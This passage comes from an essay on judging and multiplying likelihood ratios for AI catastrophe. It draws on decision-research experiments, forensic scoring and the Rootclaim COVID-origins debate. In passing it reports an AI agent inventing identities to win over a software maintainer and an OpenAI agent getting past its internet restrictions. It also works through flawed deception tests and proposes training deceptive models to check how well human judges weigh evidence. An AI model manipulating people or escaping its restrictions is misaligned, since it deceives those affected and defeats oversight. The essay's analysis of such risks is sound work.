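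Dale Griffin and Tversky later proposed a way to reconcile the two errors. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but we don't know which side. Three heads in three spins and 18 heads in 33 spins have the same likelihood ratio, about 3.4, because in both cases there are three more heads than tails. People are much more confident after the three spins. They focus on strength and adjust too little for weight, so they are overconfident when a sample is small but striking and underconfident when it is large but undramatic.

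The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in laboratory tasks, sports betting and financial markets. This matches the pattern in the table of poker chips. Their explanation is that people usually know which way a signal points but aren't sure how strong it is, so they treat every signal as roughly average in strength.

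Most of the evidence about AI catastrophe is weak, so this last finding is the most relevant. The early work on conservatism alone would suggest that people's p(doom)s move too slowly, but the later work predicts that they move too fast when the evidence is weak. Ten separate news stories, each with a ratio of 1.2 in favour of catastrophe, have a combined ratio of 6.2, which should take a person from 5% to 25%. If the person overreacts as much as the group in the first row of the table, they will arrive at 41%. One strong piece of evidence, such as an AI system that seized a data centre and held it for a week, would probably move them too little.

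Griffin and Tversky's distinction predicts a different mistake, that people will let a vivid incident count for more than a dull statistic. For example, they will remember the agent that invented identities to win over a software maintainer in the AI Security Institute's tests longer than they remember how many runs went wrong.

These errors affect the ratios as well as the posteriors. If people treat all signals as moderately strong, their reported ratios will cluster together, and a "2" from an untrained judge might mean anything from 1.1 to 10.

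### Judged ratios against true ones

Testing whether people can judge likelihood ratios requires a task that has true ratios the participants can't calculate. Lawrence Phillips designed one for a doctoral thesis, which Edwards (1966) reproduces in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. The participants were the six student journalists mentioned above, who had each written at least 4,000 words of editorials for their university newspaper. A computer counted how often their words began and ended with each pair of letters. Phillips then showed them 30 pairs and asked whether each occurred more often at the beginning or the end of their words, and how many times more often. Their answers were likelihood ratios, which Phillips could compare with the true ratios from the computer's counts.

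The journalists did moderately well. The correlation between the logarithms of the judged and true ratios averaged 0.50 in a first round and 0.60 in a second. Five of the six gave ratios that were too close to 1, which is misperception, and one gave ratios that were too extreme.

Phillips also had them do the whole task. They imagined one bag holding all the beginnings and another holding all the endings, saw ten letter pairs drawn from one of the bags, and after each draw gave their odds on which bag it was. Their final odds fell short of the correct ones by a factor of about 20 when the bag held beginnings, and by more than 1,000 when it held endings. They had mostly watched for TH and HE, the beginning and end of "the", and treated nearly every other pair as neutral. People who update a p(doom) as they read the news may well do something similar, waiting for dramatic events and overlooking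 a steady run of small ones.

Multiplying the judged ratios gave better answers only after Phillips corrected for a bias. The journalists leaned towards saying that a pair of letters was more common at the beginning of words, and multiplication compounds this bias. In the first round, one journalist's bias was a factor of 3.7 per judgement, which grows to about 450,000 over ten draws. Before the correction, one set of calculated odds favoured the wrong bag and another was more extreme than the correct odds. After it, the calculated odds lay between the journalists' own odds and the correct ones.

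Phillips could remove the bias because he knew the true ratios, but nobody knows them for AI risk. If a worried person sets the likelihood ratio for every piece of news 20% too high, their combined ratio will be 38 times too high after 20 pieces, though no single judgement will look unreasonable. One advantage of judging the posterior directly is that people who reach 99% tend to stop and ask whether they believe it.

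### Letting a machine do the multiplication

The closest historical test of the proposal is PIP (probabilistic information processing), a system that Edwards designed for the US Air Force. In PIP, people judged likelihood ratios and a computer combined them using Bayes' rule. Edwards compared PIP with three other systems in a simulation of a military warning centre.

The simulation was set in an imaginary 1975, with a 50-page history of the world since 1964. Participants considered six hypotheses. Four were specific wars, such as a Chinese attack on Japan, one was "some other major conflict", and the last was that peace would continue. Edwards's team wrote 777 reports from radar, spies and satellites, and assembled 18 sequences of 60 reports each. From 75 students with good grades, the team chose the 36 who scored best in an exam on the imaginary world, and 34 finished the experiment.

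Every participant saw the same reports and compared each war with peace, but they answered in different ways. The PIP group gave a likelihood ratio for each new report. A second group revised its posterior odds, and a third its probabilities. The fourth set a fair price for insurance against each war, which was meant to resemble how commanders actually worked. The table shows what the other groups tended to conclude when PIP reached a given probability of war:

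| PIP: ratios, multiplied by computer | Odds judged by people | Probabilities judged by people | Insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 66% |
| 50% | 37% | 43% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% | 11% | 13% |

The groups agreed closely about which hypotheses the evidence favored, with correlations of 0.85 or more between PIP's final odds and those of each other group, but PIP's odds were much more extreme. Edwards describes PIP as at least twice as efficient as the next-best group. He also describes it as four times as efficient as the insurance group in one place in the report and five times in another. The slopes behind the table give ratios of 2.4 and 3.7, respectively.

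"Efficient" here means only that PIP reached greater certainty from the same reports. The reports were fictional, so there was no correct answer, and Edwards acknowledges that the experiment couldn't show which group was unbiased. In 1966 it was natural to assume that more certainty was better, because people in laboratory experiments had been too cautious. But later research found that people tend to overreact to weak signals, and the PIP group judged most of the evidence to be weak. About 90% of its ratios were within 10% of 1, and very few were above 2. PIP's 99% may therefore have been overconfident, and the other groups' 80% closer to what the reports justified.

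Other tests gave mixed results. In an early experiment about bombing raids, probabilities calculated from judged likelihoods pointed to the right target sooner and more strongly than people's own estimates did. When the same researchers made the task more complicated, the calculated probabilities were slightly worse. A series of experiments at Ohio State University favoured PIP, though people in those experiments could often learn the likelihoods by counting past cases.

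The warning centre also differs from the AI debate in ways that flatter PIP:

- Edwards's team wrote the reports so that they'd be almost unrelated to one another, and excluded any that would contradict another. News about AI comes in connected stories.
- Edwards thought the choice of prior hardly mattered, because in a military system the flood of incoming data would swamp it within minutes. A few weak pieces of evidence a month won't swamp a gap like the one between 0.12% and 20%.
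- The participants found "some other major conflict" hard to judge. They had to learn that its likelihood depends on how probable each conflict inside it is, which took a lot of explaining. "AI causes a catastrophe" has the same structure, and the PIP group had only one such hypothesis to deal with.

In a follow-up experiment, eleven of the participants did the task again, and six of them could now see the system's running total as they judged each ratio. Their final odds moved only about 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those of the five who couldn't see it. Edwards concluded that they were partly adjusting their ratios until the display showed the answer they wanted. The groups were tiny, but a person who has told everyone that their p(doom) is 10% has a similar motive to find ratios that leave it there.

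### Can anyone check a ratio?

Vollmer suggests in the forum post *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation the same way we use probabilities?* that people should mention likelihood ratios as casually as they now mention probabilities. For example, when discussing whether minimum wages are good for low-skilled workers, someone might give the theoretical arguments a ratio of 1 to 3, a favourable empirical paper 1.2 to 1 and a survey of economists 5 to 1, which multiply to 2 to 1.

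One reader asked why the survey should be worth 5 to 1 and not 10 or 20. The reader argued that you can test probabilities, because about one in five of the things you call 20% likely should happen. But the reader saw no similar way to test an estimate of how likely economists would be to approve of minimum wages if minimum wages were harmful. Vollmer answered that a ratio comes from two probabilities, so it can be calibrated in the same way.

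Both have a point. Nobody can check a single ratio, but nobody can check a single probability either. With many ratios it's possible, as long as somebody eventually learns which hypothesis was true in each case. Forensic scientists already do this when they compare voices. They have a recording of an unknown criminal and one of a suspect, and their software estimates how probable the acoustic measurements are if the speaker is the same and if the speakers are different. To test the software, they run it on hundreds or thousands of pairs of recordings whose speakers they know. They then score the ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006:

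$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{average of } \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{LR}\right) \text{ over same-speaker pairs} + \text{average of } \log_2(1 + LR) \text{ over different-speaker pairs}\right]$$

The first term penalises small ratios when the speakers are the same, and the second penalises large ones when they're different. Software that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and perfect software scores 0. The formula is the logarithmic score for probabilities, applied to someone who starts at 50% and updates on the reported ratio.

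Suppose a simple test finds a match for 90% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs. The correct ratio is 9 for a match and 1/9 for a non-match. The score shows what happens to an examiner who reports something else:

| Ratio reported for a match (and its inverse for a non-match) | Cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 0.68 |
| 9,999 | 1.33 |

The correct ratio gets the smallest penalty, so examiners do best by reporting the ratio they believe. An examiner who reports 9,999 gets a larger penalty than one who provides no useful information.

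This kind of scoring needs many cases in which each hypothesis was true, but there will only ever be one outcome to score for whether AI causes a catastrophe. Scoring on a single outcome can also favor the worse judge. In an example from Edwards, the chips come from the mostly red bag, but by bad luck the first six are five blue and one red. Bayes' rule gives the red bag a 3% chance. If one person says 5% and another says 45%, the second gets the better score despite making much worse use of the evidence.

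People who give likelihood ratios for AI catastrophe can't be scored on those ratios, but they can be scored on other questions. Vollmer proposes a calibration game in which players give a probability for a claim, read a piece of evidence, and then give a likelihood ratio. A scoring rule scores both the first probability and the updated probability that the ratio implies. A reader suggested using questions whose answers are already known, with archived news or old Wikipedia pages as the evidence.

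The game would work better if every player had the same prior. Otherwise a player who starts at 20% on a true claim and correctly gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 4 ends at 50%, and scores worse than a player who starts at 80% and learns nothing. Starting everyone at 50% would turn the game into the test that forensic scientists use.

Researchers could also run a test much closer to AI risk by training some models to deceive their testers and others not to, then asking judges for likelihood ratios on the evaluation results without telling them which models were which. This would show whether the judges can assess evidence that a particular model is deceptive, but not whether they know how often deceptive models lead to catastrophes, which is the part of the ratio people disagree about most.

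### Getting better numbers

The usual advice is to judge each likelihood separately and then divide. Edwards's team planned to do this but gave up after six of them tried to estimate the likelihood of all 777 reports and found that irrelevant details controlled their estimates. For example, a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers on it is more probable than a report that it had candied edelweiss, whichever war is coming. Such details shrink both likelihoods by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The team switched to judging ratios and found that workable.

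The same problem comes up with GPT-6.1 Astra. The probability that OpenAI would shelve a model of exactly that name in exactly that week is minute in any world. But a person who judges only the ratio can easily focus on the catastrophe and forget to ask how often the same thing would happen if everything turned out well. A reasonable compromise is to describe the event more broadly, such as "a leading company cancels a finished model because of its own safety tests", and then estimate both likelihoods. The judge can then answer the two questions that Edwards's team taught the PIP group: under which hypothesis is the report more likely, and how many times more likely? If the two methods give very different ratios, at least one contains a mistake.

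Edwards's team also had to train people to set aside how probable the hypotheses were. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd still has to estimate what the news would look like in the lead-up to one. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay about AI debates on the forum LessWrong, calls this "mentally inhabiting" a world where the hypothesis is true. The judge should know that world well enough to work out what else would be true there. This is easy for a biased coin or a sick patient, because a world containing one looks almost the same as ours. Inhabiting someone else's model of how advanced AI will develop is much harder. The essay suggests it probably takes more than passing an ideological Turing test, which means describing an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies can't tell you don't share it.

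Few people can do this for both sides of the AI debate. A practical alternative is to have people who hold each view estimate how likely the evidence is if their view is right. A pessimist would estimate how likely a model is to be shelved on the way to a takeover, and an optimist would estimate how likely that is on the way to a good outcome. Each side might be tempted to claim that its view predicted the news perfectly, so both would have to give likelihoods for several possible news stories before any of them happened. If the stories exclude one another, each side's likelihoods can add up to no more than 100%, so neither side can give every story a high likelihood.

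Judges can practise on prediction markets by writing down a likelihood ratio for a news story before looking at how the price moved. If the price of a bet on some event jumps from 20% to 33% after the story, the traders have in effect given it a ratio of 2. This gives the judge quick feedback, although the traders may be wrong too. The essay on updating suggests a check for afterwards. If someone's ratios multiply to an enormous number but none of the evidence surprised them, it is more likely that the ratios are wrong than that they failed to notice such strong evidence.

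Small changes to how the question is asked seem to help. In Phillips and Edwards's experiments, people came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. Judges of AI evidence could use a scale marked in bits, with zero in the middle, and should keep their current p(doom) out of sight while using it. Asking half the judges about "catastrophe compared with no catastrophe" and the other half about the reverse would show whether the order affects their answers.

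Several judges are better than one, and the best simple way to combine their likelihood ratios is to average the logarithms. If one judge gives a ratio of 4 and another gives 1/4, the average logarithm is zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1 and favours neither hypothesis. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 2.1, which favours whichever hypothesis is in the numerator. Judges should write down their answers before they hear anyone else's, so that their errors are as independent as possible.

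Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. In the first round of Phillips's experiment, all six journalists leaned towards word beginnings, so a panel of them would have leaned the same way and been more confident about it. A panel of AI safety researchers could share a tendency to find news alarming, and people who build AI products could share the opposite tendency. Mixing in news that both sides agree has no bearing on catastrophe, such as a routine price cut, is one way to check for this. If the panel gives these items an average ratio of 1.1 instead of 1, its other ratios are probably too high as well, and the panel should correct them before anyone multiplies them together.

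## Multiplying several likelihood ratios when the evidence overlaps

A panel can judge every likelihood ratio correctly and still get the combined ratio wrong, because the ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Evidence is conditionally independent if someone who knew which hypothesis was true would learn nothing about one piece from another. Jane's and James's separate coin flips in the first section meet this condition, but two newspaper stories about one press release don't, because someone who has read one can guess most of the other, whichever hypothesis is true. The condition has to hold under both hypotheses, since the ratio uses both likelihoods.

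For evidence that overlaps, the chain rule of probability gives the correct total:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

The likelihood ratio for $E_1$ is the ordinary one. The ratio for $E_2$ compares how probable $E_2$ is under each hypothesis, given that $E_1$ has happened. For each later piece of evidence, the probabilities are likewise conditional on all the evidence already counted.

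Suppose someone assigns a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of catastrophe to the incident of 20 September, when an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions, and a ratio of 1.4 to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Multiplying them gives 2.1. But both events concern one company in one month, and a company that had just paused work on its most capable models would be more likely to shelve one whether or not a catastrophe was coming. If the ratio for the shelving falls to 1.1 once the incident is taken into account, the combined ratio is 1.65.

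The order in which the judge counts the observations doesn't affect the total. If the judge counts the shelving first, at 1.4, the incident adds a factor of about 1.2. A judge who estimates both orders separately and gets different totals has made a mistake. Overlap doesn't always weaken evidence, because two observations that are uninformative separately can be informative together, which matters when people pool what they know.

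### Three tests with one flaw

A made-up example shows how far multiplication can go wrong. Several tests check whether a new model is deceptive. With probability 0.3, the tests share a flaw that makes them all report deception whether or not the model is deceptive. (Perhaps they all use a prompt that models treat as an invitation to play a villain.) Otherwise, each test independently reports deception with probability 0.8 if the model is deceptive and 0.1 if it is honest.

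One report of deception then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 if the model is deceptive, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is honest. For two reports, 0.8 and 0.1 become their squares, and so on:

| Tests, all reporting deception | Probability if deceptive | Probability if honest | Correct ratio | Product of separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
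| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 4,600 |

By the chain rule, the second report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, and the third has a ratio of 0.90, so it counts slightly against deception. If the model is honest, three working tests would all report deception only once in a thousand times, so unanimous reports almost certainly come from the flaw. But three working tests would also agree on a deceptive model only about half the time. Unanimity is therefore more likely with the flaw than with working tests, whether or not the model is deceptive. For someone who starts at 50% on deception, three reports raise the probability of the flaw from 30% to 63%.

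If two tests report deception and the third doesn't, the flaw can't be present, because it would have made all three report deception. The likelihood ratio is then 14, which is much stronger evidence of deception than if all three tests had reported it.

In this example, a fourth test of the same kind would be nearly useless. A report of deception from a test that the flaw cannot affect, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, would multiply the ratio for the three earlier reports by 8, to about 17.5. A tester could also try the method on a model known to be honest, the kind of control that Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend. If the honest model passes, the flaw is absent, and the combined ratio for the three reports is 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. However, it is difficult to find an advanced model that everybody agrees is honest, and a small model trained for the purpose might pass because the misleading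 prompt has no effect on it.

### Arguments and experts that lean on each other

Arguments about AI risk can share a flaw in the same way. Some people worry that a capable system would gather resources, resist being switched off, and hide its aims during testing. All three worries depend on the assumption that advanced AI will pursue long-term goals of its own. If that assumption is plausible but false, each argument will still seem convincing, and hearing the third after the first two adds little evidence. Sceptics have the same problem. Someone may doubt that AI could plan a takeover, manage a robot factory or outwit its overseers, all because they expect future systems to resemble today's.

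Essays by the same author also overlap as evidence. Someone who has written three essays about the dangers of AI would probably write a fourth whether or not the dangers were real, so the existence of the fourth has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A new argument in it may still deserve some weight.

How much several experts' opinions add up to depends on how much each expert knows that the others don't. Lohn's two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both started at 1% and saw separate evidence, their combined probability is 81%. If they had read the same papers, including each other's, the answer is between 15% and 20%, because the second opinion is mostly another reading of the same evidence. An expert who has read a colleague's report could give a likelihood ratio for only the evidence that isn't in it.

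For measurements that follow a bell curve there is an exact correction. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ once you know the hypothesis, then $n$ measurements are worth only as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth just under two. If each of them reports a ratio of 2, the total is about 4, whereas multiplying all hundred would give about $10^{30}$. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the same ceiling for scientific results that share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data. The correlation between AI experts' errors is itself a guess, but almost any plausible guess above zero makes a survey of hundreds of experts much weaker than it looks.

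### Why very large ratios are suspect

A single likelihood ratio can also be too large if the person who calculated it misunderstood the rival hypothesis. Suppose an observation is almost impossible under your model of a world without a catastrophe, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the observation has probability 0.5. The observation's overall probability in a world without a catastrophe is then at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. Its probability in a world heading for a catastrophe is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 40, even if the observation's probability under your model is one in a billion.

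Under this limit, someone who starts at 0.12%, like the sceptical camp in the first section, could reach at most 4.6% from one such observation. When several observations depend on the same model, their combined limit is far lower than the product of their separate limits. If each observation has an independent 50% chance when the model is wrong, three of them together can have a ratio of at most 160, while multiplying three separate limits of 40 would allow 64,000.

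The argument comes from work on physical disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

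Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, used about 30 steps to show that the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, which is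 far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the survival of the Earth and visible stars, but any living observer would see a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. Two researchers pointed this out and corrected for it after the collider had been running for five years.

Physicists sometimes give much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of disaster below $10^{-40}$. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the overall probability of disaster would be $10^{-13}$, which is still tiny but $10^{27}$ times higher.

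When an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers extremely high estimates. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of AI catastrophe but has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% if it is flawed, the overall probability is about 96%. If an argument instead implies a one-in-a-million risk, with the same 5% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if it is flawed, the overall probability is about 0.25%. The change matters more for the sceptic, who might otherwise have ignored the risk.

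Independent arguments can raise the limit. The Large Hadron Collider's safety study first argued that any black holes produced there would decay, then that any that didn't decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and finally that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Each argument covers a way the previous one might fail. In the example with the limit of 40, a second, independent reason to think the observation improbable in a safe world, also with a 5% chance of being wrong, would raise the limit to 800.

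The limit depends on both the 5% and how probable the observation is if you are wrong. A lottery winner starts with odds of perhaps 100 million to one against having won, but is right to believe they have won once the money arrives, because it would almost never arrive by mistake. Large ratios are therefore common in daily life, but they are rarer in disputes, where having an intelligent opponent is a reason to think that your model of their hypothesis may be wrong.

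### The Rootclaim debate

Probably the largest public trial of such calculations on a one-off event concerned the origin of COVID-19. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, runs Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions by multiplying explicit factors. The blogger Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, a long account of the debate from 2024. One Rootclaim analysis asks whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. It starts from the rate among Russian men in their sixties, about 14%, divides by two because he hasn't lost his hair, multiplies by six because his face looks swollen, and after several more steps puts the chance that he is free of cancer at 86%. (Cancer treatment can cause both hair loss and swelling. A man with all his hair is less likely to be having treatment,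 so by the chain rule the swelling should probably count for less than six.)

Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no public profile, took the bet and argued for zoonosis, meaning that the virus passed naturally from animals to people. They chose two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. There were three sessions, in which each side argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours in all. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf in the session on viral genetics. Both judges decided for Miller.

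The judges, both debaters, Alexander and another viewer, Daniel Filan, all produced their own calculations. A reader's list in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* gives the totals as logarithms, which convert to these odds:

| Person | Role | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Argued for a lab leak | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |
| Alexander | Reviewer | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
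| Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 320 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Miller | Argued for zoonosis | $5 \times 10^{20}$ to 1 for zoonosis |

The six totals span 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's total they span about six, and the four neutral people's totals differ by a factor of about 80. (Alexander's review puts these last two figures at seven orders of magnitude and a factor of 50.) A factor of 16 is enough to move a probability from 80% to 20%, so even the neutral group would have disagreed about the answer if the evidence had been more balanced.

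Much of the serious disagreement was about one piece of evidence, the cluster of early cases at the Huanan seafood market, where traders sold live wild animals. Miller said only one person in 10,000 in Wuhan worked there, so a leaked virus had one chance in 10,000 of first appearing among its traders. Wilf thought a large, crowded market was a natural place for any outbreak to surface, and that putting the probability for a leaked virus under 1% was overconfident. He put the probability of an outbreak there below 3% if the virus had jumped naturally from animals (zoonosis), because earlier spillovers had mostly happened elsewhere. His figures make the likelihood ratio in favour of zoonosis at most about 3, against Miller's 10,000. Alexander started at 10,000, divided by four because the market provided only some of the opportunities for the virus to jump from animals, and then by five out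 of respect for Wilf's confidence, which leaves 500. Stansifer thought the positive samples within the market favoured zoonosis by a further factor of 15, but left this out of his main calculation.

Their estimates were closer on other points. To estimate the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan, the city with the laboratory, Wilf divided its population by the urban population of East Asia and got 1.5%. Miller used South China and got 3%, and later said it might be as high as 10%.

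Miller got most of his total by multiplying. On one slide, he multiplied about twenty unlikely stages and reached odds of more than $10^{25}$ to one against a lab leak. Some stages concerned the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's genetic code that helps it infect human cells. Perhaps there was one chance in 10 that engineers would choose such an odd design, and one in 20 that they would add another odd feature. Multiplying gives one in 200, but that is too low because scientists who do one odd thing are more likely to do another.

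Deigin suggested that the scientists might have been imitating nature on purpose, to study how pandemics begin. Like the shared flaw in the tests, this possibility limits the combined likelihood ratio. If there is a 2% chance that the scientists were imitating nature well, then all the natural-looking features together can't favour zoonosis over a lab leak by more than 50 to 1, however many features there are.

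### Model error on both sides

Wilf thinks that odds as extreme as 10,000 to one are seldom justified outside well-understood fields. He gives the example of a prosecutor who says that a DNA match has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring if the suspect is innocent, though a laboratory mistake or planted evidence is far more likely than that. For the same reason, Rootclaim gave the furin cleavage site a factor of only 20 or 30 (Alexander's review gives both figures), though Wilf says he could have claimed a million.

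Miller did not reduce his figures in this way. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that the judges had ended up with something like an average of his own cautious numbers and Miller's extreme ones, which favoured zoonosis. The judges dispute that their verdicts depended on the calculations. Even so, a limit on large ratios is fair only if everybody applies it, because a person who applies it alone weakens their own case.

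Wilf also noticed that large ratios should rarely appear on both sides of one question. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of meeting evidence that favours its rival by a factor of 10,000 or more is at most one in 10,000. Someone who finds such a ratio for each side has more likely made a mistake than seen such a rare coincidence.

Alexander accepted this and lowered some of his factors, but added that people who look at fifty features of a virus should expect to find about one coincidence that had a one-in-fifty chance. The same check would help someone who gave the incidents of summer 2026 a ratio of 1,000 in favour of catastrophe and the companies' response a ratio of 1,000 against it.

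### How much the comparison proves

The figure of 23 orders of magnitude is unfair to Miller, as Alexander later admitted. During the debate, Wilf gave odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak to show where a calculation would end up if it made no allowance for human error. Miller answered with an even more extreme number for the other side. When Alexander compiled his table, Wilf asked him to use Rootclaim's adjusted figures, and Alexander agreed. Miller had no adjusted figures and didn't ask for a change, so the table compared Rootclaim's considered estimate with a number Miller had offered as a joke.

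The smaller spread among the neutral people is harder to interpret. Their totals combine priors with likelihood ratios, and they had divided the evidence differently, so Alexander had to fit their calculations into one format. He and Miller argued over whether separate entries for the prior chance of a lab leak, the outbreak's location in Wuhan and the chance of the virus escaping from that particular laboratory counted something twice. All four had also watched the same debate, in which Miller was generally agreed to have performed better, so their errors were probably correlated and the spread may understate how much independent analysts would differ. Alexander left out a Bayesian analysis by the physicist Michael Weissman, which favoured a lab leak, because translating it into the common format would have taken too long.

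The calculations may not have been what changed people's minds. Alexander's first version contained errors and gave zoonosis 99.999%, and he had planned to ignore it and go on believing about 90%. Stansifer doubted that the method suited the question and included a calculation only because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren was relieved when his agreed with his intuition, and wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". Legibility is a more modest benefit than Wilf hoped for, but it is still useful. Two people who are each 99% sure of opposite answers differ in their odds by a factor of almost 10,000, and the table shows that much of the difference between Wilf and his critics came from the market evidence.

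The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so nobody can say who was closest. Wilf says Alexander's own figures would give a lab leak a 94% probability if the market evidence were left out, and *COVID origins debate* (Wilf 2024) presents Alexander's treatment of the market as the main mistake. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* also criticizes Alexander's Bayesian reasoning line by line and objects to its general method.

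Some of the published inputs have changed as well. A 2022 paper in *Science* by Pekar and colleagues gave odds of 99 to 1 that the virus had entered humans twice, which would fit an outbreak among market animals. Correcting a coding error reduced the odds to 6 to 1. *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error* argues that correcting a further mistake, in the Bayesian reasoning, makes a single introduction more likely. *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, due September 2026) disputes the mapping of early cases that much of the argument for a market origin relies on. Adequately allowing for model error in 2022 would have made the odds much lower than 99 to 1.

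Alexander proposed a better trial than another debate, which was to train five people in Rootclaim's method, have them analyse the same question separately, and see whether they get similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade a wide audience but had no better idea. The trial would suit AI risk well, since researchers can measure agreement between analysts without waiting for a catastrophe.

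### Ways of handling overlap

There are four common remedies for overlapping evidence: judging it in groups, drawing a Bayesian network, shrinking the exponents of the ratios, and capping them. The shared-flaw example makes it possible to compare them, because the correct answers are known:

| Method | Three tests report deception | Two report deception, one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply as if independent | 12.6 | 1.2 |
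| Treat the group as one report, following the majority | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Raise each ratio to the power 1/3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Cap each ratio at 2, or at 1/2 if it is below 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 2.2 | 14 |

Grouping means judging a single likelihood ratio for all the evidence that shares a source. The economist Andrew Levin, for example, split the overall Bayes factor for COVID's origin into four components. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) discusses his analysis, with some doubt about whether Bayesian inference suits the problem. For AI in 2026, one group might contain everything OpenAI disclosed about its own models, and another might contain the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

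Judging a group of observations together accounts for their overlap without any mathematics, but people must then combine them in their heads, which the poker chip experiments suggest they do badly. The groups also overlap with each other, since the institute tested OpenAI's agents. Grouping works best when the items in a group are nearly copies of one another, as with ten newspaper stories from one interview.

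A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what, with probabilities for each item. In the example, arrows run to each test from the model's honesty and from the shared flaw. A computer then considers every combination of causes and does the chain-rule arithmetic. Only this method gets both columns right, because only it represents the fact that a clean test rules out the flaw. But it takes more work, since an item with five yes-or-no influences can need 32 separate probabilities, most of which would be guesses for AI risk. A network also leaves out any shared cause that nobody thought of, so its precise output can hide the most important overlap.

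A quicker method is to raise each ratio to a power below 1 before multiplying. With three ratios of 2.3, a person might use a power of 1/3 if they think the reports are nearly copies, or 1/2 if they think half of each report is new. In bits, this counts only a fraction of each weight. The conservatism of laboratory subjects has the same form, and although it was a mistake with independent chips, it might be sensible with the news. However, the method can only move the combined ratio towards 1, so it makes the divided result look worthless when it is the strongest evidence in the table.

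Capping protects against model error more than against overlap. A cap of 40 would have reduced Miller's 10,000 for the market, but it has no effect on a long run of small ratios, such as sixty ratios of 1.1, which multiply to about 300. Capping each item separately can also imply an absurd total. Alexander describes someone who lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, refuses to be more than 99% sure that each one is false. If the reasons are independent, these estimates imply only a 37% chance that the sun will rise. A person who caps individual ratios should therefore also cap the total for everything that depends on one model.

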